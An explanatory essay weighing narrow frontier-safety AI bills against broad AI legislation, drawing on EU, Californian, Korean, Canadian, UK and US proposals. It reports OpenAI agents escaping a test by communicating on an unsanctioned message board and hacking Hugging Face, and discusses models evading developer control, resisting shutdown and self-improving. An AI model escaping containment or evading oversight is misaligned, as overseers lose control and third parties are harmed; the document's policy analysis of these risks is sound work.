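# Broad and narrow AI bills: what legislation on AI should cover

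## What makes an AI bill narrow or broad

A narrow bill on artificial intelligence (AI) deals only with severe dangers from the most capable AI models and puts duties on the few firms that develop them. A broad bill also covers everyday uses of AI, the organizations that use it, or other AI policy, such as funding for regulators.

A narrow bill might apply only to half a dozen companies, requiring them to test their strongest models before release, for instance for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to give the government the results. A broad bill could include the same duty and add rules for the software a local council uses to check benefit claims, plus a budget for the watchdogs that enforce those rules. Newspapers would call either one "the AI bill", but the narrow one would not help a person whose housing benefit stops because a program flagged their claim.

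Existing law covers software of this kind. The European Union (EU) has a general law on AI, the AI Act. The European Commission's guidance on the Act, *Essential Services*, classes any system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as "high-risk". This applies even if a human case handler takes over after the flag, because the flag alone can delay or stop a payment. Programs that local authorities use to ration hours of home care are also high-risk, but a program that only translates applications is not subject to the duties for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those duties until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

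### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems built directly on them. The UK government's definition covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the category changes over time, and a firm's best model of two years ago has probably dropped out of it. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, quotes the definition and still calls the term poorly defined. The term caught on despite this problem. Its appeal in 2023, according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's history of British AI policy, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), was that governments could limit themselves to a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone.

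A statute needs a more precise test than "most advanced". The usual one is a compute threshold, a cut-off based on the number of calculations used to train a model. These are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Under Article 51 of the EU Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as highly capable unless its developer shows otherwise, and the European Commission can designate other models of equivalent capability. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning.

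Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing behind the most capable models grows fourfold a year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds amounts to about twenty months of growth. A fixed threshold therefore broadens a law without any amendment, because firms well behind the leaders eventually cross it. California partly guards against this by applying its heavier duties only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The EU relies on the Commission to change its threshold.

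A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer puts it to use. In the benefits example, the software company is the developer and the council is the deployer. Article 3 of the EU Act, again in the Commission's text, makes the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider", and it includes public authorities in both categories. "Deploy" means something different in SB 53, where a company deploys a model by making it available to others. A bank or council that only uses the model is therefore not a deployer under SB 53 and has no duties under it.

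A sector regulator is an existing authority that deals with AI within its own field. British examples are Ofcom for communications, the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance. Ritchie and colleagues describe a long-standing British policy of letting these bodies regulate the use of AI while leaving the development of frontier models unregulated. Even the use of AI is not fully covered, since educational technology, as the Tony Blair Institute points out, has no regulator.

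The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a part of government that tests advanced models. It has no regulatory powers, and companies have given it access voluntarily. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Parliament to establish AISI in law as an independent technical body but leave enforcement to others, arguing that companies would trust a regulator less.

The last distinction is between an Act and the rules made under it. The legislature votes on the text of an Act, but delegated powers in that text let ministers or regulators fill in or change details later without a new Act. Most of a bill's breadth can lie in these powers. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, which Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced in the UK Parliament in November 2023, has only nine short sections. Yet ministers could use regulations under it to create a new AI Authority,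 rewrite the Authority's functions or dissolve it, and those regulations could also create criminal offences and impose fees and fines. Some regulations would need a vote in both Houses, while others would stand unless one House rejected them. In California, legislators removed from SB 53 a power for the state's Attorney General to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, a department sends the legislators recommendations each year.

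### Harms, actors and functions

People may call a bill broad because it addresses more kinds of harm, binds more kinds of actors, or serves more functions. A bill can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in the others, which is one reason arguments about breadth keep repeating without being resolved.

SB 53 shows how tightly a drafter can define harm. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, confines "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done something in particular: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fault that wrongly cut off a hundred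 thousand benefit claims would not count. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" from the largest models is already wider, since it takes in fundamental rights and effects on society as a whole. South Korea's AI Basic Act goes further into ordinary life. Its category of "high-impact AI", in the translation published as CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), runs from nuclear plants and drinking water to loan assessments and the marking of schoolchildren, and the government can add areas by decree. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

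A bill covers more actors the further its duties extend down the chain from developer to user. SB 53 applies only to developers. The EU Act also covers importers, distributors and deployers, but exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Lord Holmes's bill would cover "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI" and require each one to have a designated AI officer. On a plain reading, that includes a corner shop with a chatbot on its website. Ministers could presumably soften this in regulations, but the bill has no exemption for small firms.

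A bill can also be broad in its functions, though this is the least visible kind of breadth. Most debate concerns duties on companies, but a bill can also raise or spend money, set up institutions, or govern the state's own conduct. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a critical study from the US think tank ITIF, calls South Korea's Act the first national law to combine strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in one statute. The Act requires a national AI plan every three years, creates a safety institute and a committee under the president, and directs support to small firms. The committee's subcommittees review a government AI budget of 10.1 trillion won for 2026, about three times the 2025 budget.

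The text of a law is most likely to mislead about funding. Article 70 of the EU Act requires member states to give their AI authorities adequate financial and human resources, but the money comes from national budgets. SB 53 provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but the group will be formed only if the legislature separately votes the funds. Much of the argument is therefore about packages, which are several AI measures offered together in one bill or in a planned set of bills and budget decisions. The Tony Blair Institute accepted a narrow bill inside a broad package. The first bill could cover frontier safety alone, provided that the government greatly increased the AI funding of existing regulators and published a timetable for laws on other risks. The institute also suggested a more accurate title, such as "frontier-AI safety bill", because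 "AI bill" leads people to expect more.

### Breadth and strictness

A law's breadth is the range of things it covers, and its strictness is how much it demands of those it covers. The two vary separately. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month halt to training runs larger than the one behind GPT-4, then a recent OpenAI model. A law to that effect would have applied to very few firms but completely stopped their training runs above that size. Ritchie and colleagues also describe a 2018 proposal from a House of Lords committee for a voluntary code under which technology companies would tell people when AI played a part in "significant or sensitive decisions". That code would have applied across the whole economy without forbidding anything.

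Legislators themselves confuse how much a bill covers with how much it demands. Shortly before SB 53 passed, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), listed the ways amendments had "narrowed" the bill to meet opposition. Some did reduce its coverage. Raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million removed firms from the stricter rules, and dropping models below the compute threshold removed more. Other amendments kept the same firms covered but demanded less of them, cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030. An opponent who calls a bill too broad may really object to the size of the fine, which a minister can cut without dropping any subject from the bill.

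A single law can also be strict in one part and mild in another. The EU Act bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and requires little more than disclosure for certain other systems. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three tracks in that law, which cover transparency, the safety of frontier models, and high-impact uses. Both laws therefore contain something close to a narrow bill.

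### Five laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Harms | Who has duties | Functions beyond duties on firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Unfair or unsafe decisions about individuals, up to systemic risks from the largest models | Developers, importers, distributors and deployers, including public authorities | Supervisory authorities; rules for the state's own use of AI |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic incidents only | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Whistleblower protection; plan for a public computing cluster |
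| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | Risks to life, safety and basic rights; safety of very large models | Organisations that develop AI or offer products and services with it | National strategy; industry support; safety institute; state decisions classed as high-impact |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA (2022 bill, never passed) | Physical, psychological and economic harm; biased output | Mainly private firms that build, supply or run high-impact systems | A commissioner to help enforce the law |
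| Lord Holmes's UK bill (2023, not passed) | Any risk from AI, including discrimination and misuse of copyright work | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | An AI Authority; supervised trials of new products; public consultation |

In an article on the Korean law, Sun Gyoo Kang notes that it resembles both the EU Act and AIDA. The three address similar harms but differ in how they apply to government. The EU and Korean laws would both cover the council's benefits software, whereas AIDA exempted federal government institutions. Lord Holmes's bill applies widely to private business, but it places its officer and audit duties on "any business", a phrase that does not naturally include a council. A broad bill may therefore still omit what a particular supporter of broad legislation cares about most.

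The United Kingdom offers the fullest example of the choice between a narrow and a broad bill, because its politicians and campaigners have been debating it since 2024. Labour won that year's election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", while others pressed for something wider. The question is still open. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree which risks its rules should address. In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

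## The case for a bill confined to frontier safety

Supporters of a narrow bill make four claims. Existing regulators cover everyday harms from AI but not the severe risks of frontier models. A law that applies to only a handful of firms can impose strict requirements on them without burdening small ones. The risk is urgent and Parliament has little time. Finally, a regulator responsible only for frontier safety can build the expertise it needs.

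### Risks that no regulator covers

Britain's sector regulators deal with AI when somebody uses it. Ritchie and colleagues describe how governments kept to this approach even when they were worried. The 2021 National AI Strategy suggested leaving AI to existing regulators for the time being. Ministers who had proposed a new regulator for online harms gave the job to Ofcom instead.

Under this arrangement, nobody has to deal with a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter asking the AI minister what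 reporting requirements applied and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. No bank or hospital was using the agents, so unless the hack exposed personal data, it is hard to see which sector regulator would have had a reason to investigate.

Critics also dispute the claim that existing law takes care of everyday harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists a lack of effective remedy and a fragmented regulatory landscape among the problems. The government's 2021 strategy had already listed contradictory approaches between sectors and overlapping mandates as drawbacks of relying on existing regulators. For example, someone refused a loan by a program may be legally in the right but unable to find out what went wrong.

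Supporters of a narrow bill can answer that strengthening weak protection is a different task from creating protection where none exists. Ministers can give an existing sector regulator more money or clearer powers, but no regulator is responsible for a model that escapes during testing. That is a good reason to deal with frontier AI in its own bill, though other AI issues still need attention, as the Tony Blair Institute recognised when it paired a narrow bill with a broad package of measures.

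### Few firms, heavy duties

A bill aimed at the largest developers can impose duties too heavy for a start-up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who check its work from inside the company with access much like an employee's. A ten-person company that sells scheduling software to dentists could not do that, and a narrow bill would not require it to. The drafter of a broad bill has to choose between mild duties for everyone and a long list of exemptions.

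The trouble is that the few firms are mostly outside the UK. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the committee expects these models to spread faster because of their low cost. A British company could run one without the developer dealing with the UK. Ritchie and colleagues add that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets.

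One reply is that Parliament could attach duties to supplying a model to British customers, whatever the developer's nationality. Another is that the UK could pursue an international agreement alongside the bill. The committee has called for evidence on a global convention in 2027, when the UK holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Neither approach would help with a model that people have already downloaded. A broad bill has an advantage here because its duties on deployers would bind the British organisation that runs the model.

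### Urgency

On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". Burnham read the passage to MPs the next day, and the business committee's chair published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and could not say whether AI might come to build more capable AI without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

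Legislatures move more slowly than AI develops. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. By September he had concluded, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must also slow down so that the work of preventing harm can catch up. Legislation has been slow in Britain too, where there is still no law on frontier safety more than two years after Labour promised binding rules. Supporters of a frontier safety bill expect a short bill on one subject to pass sooner than a long one on many.

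Legislating quickly is risky when people disagree about the dangers a law should address. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Parliament could write the wrong tests into law and then take years to correct them. Amodei concedes that it was hard to design the right policies while AI's largest effects still lay ahead.

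This uncertainty weakens the case for some duties more than others. Incident reports and access for government testers are useful whether the risk turns out large or small, because they are how a government would find out. Giving a government the power to block a model requires more confidence that the danger is real. Waiting for agreement has also worked badly before. In 2018 a House of Lords committee, whose report Ritchie and colleagues quote, thought many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", expected the real risks to be mundane, and saw no need for new regulation. Eight years later the government's own testers were writing to the Prime Minister about AI that helps to build AI.

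### One kind of expertise

Few people know how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon or break out of the computer it runs on, and the companies whose models need testing want to hire the same people. Supporters of a narrow bill want the regulator to concentrate on recruiting them. A regulator that also had to judge the use of AI in exam marking and tenancy checks would spend much of its budget and its managers' time on that work instead.

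However, frontier AI may be less of a single subject than this suggests. The business committee itself says that frontier systems differ from conventional tools because they serve many purposes. The same model can write malicious code, give a teenager bad medical advice and sift job applications. A regulator enforcing a general duty to prevent harm would soon be dealing with child protection and discrimination, which other bodies know better.

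The new regulator could consult those bodies. Four of them, including Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, set up a forum in 2020 to share their work on digital issues. Skill in testing models is scarce, so where the testers work matters most, and supporters of frontier regulation disagree about this. The committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI, as did the Tony Blair Institute, which feared that companies would otherwise lose trust in the testers. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed making AISI the regulator, with power to enforce safety standards. A separate regulator would have to either hire a second set of testers or rely on AISI's. A single body would avoid the duplication but risk losing companies' trust.

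### What a British frontier bill would contain

The business committee's report, published on 18 November 2026, is the most detailed official guide to what such a bill might include. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and came out just five weeks after the committee's inquiry began. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee opened the inquiry on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and government officials.

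The first gap on the list is that British law does not define which harms from frontier AI are acceptable or what level of risk requires action. Without those definitions, a regulator has no standard to judge a model against. Next, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to a model before its public release, but a statute could make that access a right. The committee also finds no independent verification of companies' safety claims, so a developer can report that a model passed its tests without any outside check.

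Two more gaps concern the time before release. Companies train models and use them internally before selling them, and the committee wants controls on that stage, including enforceable containment rules. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July shows why these controls are needed. The committee also says that developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. Requiring this evidence would shift the burden of proof to developers. At present, anyone who thinks a model is unsafe has to make the case, usually with less information than the developer has.

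The UK also has no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The power to halt deployment is the most demanding item on the list. The committee wants it because, if AISI judged a model too dangerous to release and its developer disagreed, the developer could release it anyway. The committee holds that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

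Such a power does little once a developer has published a model's weights, because no order can recall the copies. The committee therefore lists safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. The last two gaps are inadequate liability and redress for people who are harmed, and insufficient protection for whistleblowers. Addressing them would take a bill beyond technical safety into compensation and employment law, although a drafter could confine these provisions to frontier developers.

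All ten could go into one bill for a few firms, but the committee does not think that such a bill would be enough. It describes five "distinct but interlocking approaches" that may be necessary:

- targeted laws and regulation against known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies
- criminal offences for misusing models to cause harm
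- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The committee thinks each approach has limitations if pursued alone, and it asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would work together. Supporters of a narrow bill could draft it almost directly from the committee's list of gaps, but they cannot cite the committee as support for leaving digital rights out of the government's plans.

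Ritchie and colleagues reached a similar position in 2025, proposing a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. Under principles-based rules, a statute sets out what developers must achieve, such as keeping the risk of catastrophe low, and the regulator decides what counts as achieving it as the technology changes. Such rules would not go out of date as a fixed compute threshold does, but companies would know less in advance about what they must do, and Parliament would hand over more of the decisions. The proposals also extended beyond the frontier, to defences against the misuse of AI tools for biological design and updated law on copyright, discrimination and AI agents.

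### Two proposals from one American company

In the United States, Anthropic has proposed two versions of a frontier AI law, one as a draft bill and one as an outline. They cover nearly the same topics but differ considerably in strictness.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026, after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk that exceeded the casualty or damage thresholds in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check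 companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on frontier AI.

Safety advocates objected that all this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

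The court procedure drew the angriest response. A judge would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim also criticized the draft as too rigid because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would override state laws, only a new Act of Congress could tighten the rules.

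Hashim did find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company then promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

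Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

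Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the outline was poorly received outside Anthropic. One objection dates from Amodei's September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asked why the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had welcomed the September plan, which suggests that it was not simply meant to hold back rivals. Their support does not answer Karpf's objection, because the leading firms may all prefer rules that they helped to write.

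When a law covers only half a dozen companies, those companies understand the subject best and have the strongest reason to lobby over every clause, which is a weakness of narrow bills in general. But the critics of Anthropic's draft wanted licensed evaluators and a government able to act, and did not ask Congress to add copyright or welfare software. A bill can provide what they wanted and still cover only frontier safety.

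### A ban on superintelligence

The narrowest proposal in Britain deals with AI that nobody has yet built. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI in the UK. He told Parliament that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Sobel accepts that AI promises vast benefits, but he says superintelligence is different because it would be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. If he is right, testing and incident reports are the wrong tools, because the first serious incident might be impossible to correct.

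More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support three days later. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. They also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement through the G20.

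Even a bill that bans only superintelligence has to define it. ControlAI, which published the letter, has drafted its own full text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ from Sobel's. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. No developer could be sure in advance that a model would fall short of that definition, so the draft also restricts "precursors". These include computing power, skills such as hacking and manipulating people without human direction, and the automation of AI research.

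The precursors extend a ban on a future technology to present work. Under ControlAI's text, it would be a crime to recklessly risk helping to develop superintelligence, and a court would presume a substantial risk if the person's work had materially improved one of the listed skills. It would also be an offence in itself to let AI systems shape AI research without a person approving each important stage. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. London-based Google DeepMind would have to look closely at how it uses AI in its own research.

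An American bill has the same problem. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they would prohibit. A higher threshold could avoid this, but a ban that applied only to unmistakable superintelligence might apply too late to be useful.

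The British government said that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. Parliament listed the bill's second reading for 13 November, but a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without ministers' support. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the business committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham has since taken up part of what the signatories wanted. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, but he did not call on Parliament to ban any.

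Sobel thinks Britain needs more than a ban. Six days after he introduced his bill, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs, called for a new oversight body to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

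## The case for a broad AI bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights held ten hearings before it published its report in September 2026. According to the committee, witnesses described software that profiles prisoners in ways that affect Black and minority ethnic people most, programs that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, facial recognition in public places, and fake sexual images of women and girls. The argument for a broad bill starts from the fact that hardly any of this requires the world's most capable model.

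### Harm from ordinary systems

A frontier law can miss a harm because the model that causes it is too small to be covered. A program that ranks job applicants or scores benefit claims can be a simple statistical model, trained with many billions of times less computation than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A narrow bill can also miss a harm because the harm is too small. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a Norwegian man who typed a question about himself into a large language model. The answer included his town and his children's approximate ages, along with a false claim that he had murdered two of them and tried to murder the third. Even if the model was a frontier model, a false accusation against one man falls far short of the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition of a catastrophe.

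Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, spoke at the same hearing in October 2025. He said automated decisions spread discrimination further than before, since any business can now buy a tool that sifts CVs. Ministers had described their promised bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and he expected it to be too narrow to deal with the effects of systems such as ChatGPT.

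The obvious objection is that if Parliament has time for only one AI bill, it should deal with the worst danger first. A council that gets a benefit decision wrong can reverse it and pay the arrears, but nobody can undo a pandemic that began with an engineered virus. Birtwistle answered that considerable research supports the everyday risks, while the extreme ones were still "less well understood", and that it was sensible to prepare for both. His answer has been weaker since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, and it doesn't show which harms are worse, only which are better understood.

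The evidence on present harms also has a weakness, because it consists largely of individual cases. These show that the harm is real, but not how many people in Britain have been refused a job or a payment because of a faulty program. Supporters of a broad bill can fairly reply that nobody will have good figures while organizations are free not to disclose their use of AI.

### From model to product

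The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered patients a chatbot that advised them to restrict calories and measure their body fat with callipers. Fong used the case to show what can happen when software replaces a counsellor. The same advice might do an athlete no harm, but it was dangerous for these patients. The charity knew who would be using the chatbot far better than any model developer could. A developer could thoroughly test its model for help with weapons or hacking without learning anything about this risk.

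Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the literature and interviewing experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. They found that tests of models are useful but not enough on their own to show that products built on those models are safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

Existing duties fall mainly on deployers, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) confirms. A supporter of a narrow bill can therefore reply that a law on developers fills the real gap.

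A narrow bill would fill only part of this gap, because the developer's new duties would concern catastrophes, not the faults that affect recruiters and landlords. A bias in a large model passes into every product that other companies build on it, and Birtwistle said that the organizations deploying those products cannot audit the model for such faults. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that powerful developers are free to pass liability on to their customers. A recruitment agency with twenty staff may therefore be held liable for discrimination that it had no way to detect.

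Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, suggested that buyers could set conditions and refuse to buy from developers who did not meet them. The National Health Service could probably do that, but the agency with twenty staff could not. The buyer's position has also become harder, as Fong's comparison with older medical equipment shows. Heart monitors have long suggested diagnoses, but the doctor, who has trained for years to understand the machine and its limits, remains responsible for reading the trace. With many AI systems, nobody can explain how the program reached its answer.

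These arguments make a convincing case for giving developers duties that go beyond catastrophic risk, but a weaker case for giving new duties to every business that uses AI.

### Missing regulators and missing remedies

At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Birtwistle, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, listed fields with no regulator to deal with AI, including recruitment, employment and the administration of taxes and benefits. The institute's earlier *Regulating AI in the UK*, a briefing on the previous government's March 2023 white paper, found significant gaps in coverage and inadequate safeguards for people subject to AI-assisted decisions.

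To obtain redress, a person has to find out that AI played a part in a decision, learn roughly what it did, identify who is responsible, and then afford a challenge. A legal analysis that the institute commissioned from the AWO agency found that the ways to enforce data and human rights would not work for most people in most cases. Going to court is expensive, and the claimant is likely to lose. Even a person who knows what went wrong may not obtain redress. Fong described Jess Smith, a Paralympian born without one lower arm, who found that an image generator kept adding the missing arm to pictures of her. When she contacted the company, it had very little to offer.

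In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd said that AI has so many applications that the law should regulate most systems at the point of use, where existing regulators already understand the risks and the market. She also warned that a single AI regulator for legal services would duplicate the work of existing ones. In January the government had asked 19 regulators for plans to enable safe innovation with AI. Lord Harper, a Conservative, wanted a short Act requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, with no new regulator.

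The regulators' remits are wider than critics sometimes imply. In February 2026, a witness from the Information Commissioner's Office told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the office's remit covers any point in the AI supply chain where somebody processes personal data. That includes nearly every automated decision about an individual, such as those in recruitment and benefits.

Still, a data protection regulator is better placed to judge whether an employer used someone's records lawfully than whether it was right to dismiss them. Letters to 19 regulators also do nothing for a field that has no regulator. Supporters of a broad bill have a strong case that there is a problem here, but Parliament could address it without a general law on AI, by strengthening data protection law so that more people learn when software has helped to decide their case.

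### The fear of a single chance

Finally, supporters of a broad bill argue that if the first AI Act covers only frontier models, ministers may declare the subject closed, and it could be years before Parliament considers another bill to cover what the Act left out.

The record so far makes this plausible. The frontier bill that the government proposed in the King's Speech of July 2024 has still not appeared. Parker reports in *Great public expectations*, an opinion piece for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, a paper of February 2026, Lord Holmes complains that successive governments have declined to pass economy-wide AI legislation since 2016.

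The same record can also be used to argue against a broad bill, because if Parliament finds it this hard to pass a short bill, it may never pass a long one. People harmed by benefits software would then be no better off than under a narrow Act. Lord Harper told peers that Parliament should not still be discussing an AI law in seven years, as he said had happened with the Online Safety Act.

To get round this difficulty, Birtwistle suggested that Parliament could pass a framework Act that creates the institutions and powers and leaves the detailed rules until later, as it had recently done for automated vehicles. It could also begin with what he called "no regrets" requirements, which the country will need whatever happens, such as transparency from the largest companies. A framework Act is quicker to write than a full code, but its breadth would depend on ministers later using the powers.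 People who fear that ministers will lose interest after one Act have little reason to trust them to do so.

### The human rights committee's bill

The committee's report has 233 paragraphs and 20 recommendations. It does not include draft clauses (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), but the recommendations are specific enough to show what kind of law the committee wants.

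The law would sort AI systems by risk. It would set light requirements for low-risk uses, such as the committee's examples of planning a party, shopping and simple office tasks, and stricter requirements for more dangerous systems. The committee wants the Act to state broad principles and a regulator to set out the detail in codes of practice.

At the top, the law would prohibit some uses. The committee proposes banning subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, and "inappropriate" profiling or use of biometric data, such as face scans. A public consultation would settle the exact list. Birtwistle told the committee that Network Rail and Transport for London had tried technology that infers emotions, so that ban would affect work that has already begun in Britain. The scope of the bans on profiling and biometric data would depend heavily on what "inappropriate" came to mean.

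Systems that pose a high risk to human rights but are not on the banned list would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. This is the requirement most likely to alarm businesses. A medicines regulator can approve products one at a time because there are relatively few of them and each has a defined use, but a company may update an AI system every week and its customers may find new uses for it. The committee does not want to place unjustified burdens on business, and whether it can avoid doing so depends largely on how many systems count as high-risk.

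Everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would also have a duty of due diligence, which is a duty to take reasonable steps to find and prevent harm. The duty would vary with the organization's role and the gravity of the risk. For example, a developer might have to examine its training data for bias, and an employer might have to check the results for its own applicants. The committee considers the EU's AI Act a useful starting point for working out who should do what.

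Organizations would have to state when they use AI systems that can significantly affect people, and clearly explain their purpose. The committee would also tighten the rules on automated decisions. Many safeguards do not apply if a person takes part in the decision, so an organization can avoid them by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. The committee does not consider the mere presence of a "human in the loop" to be meaningful involvement.

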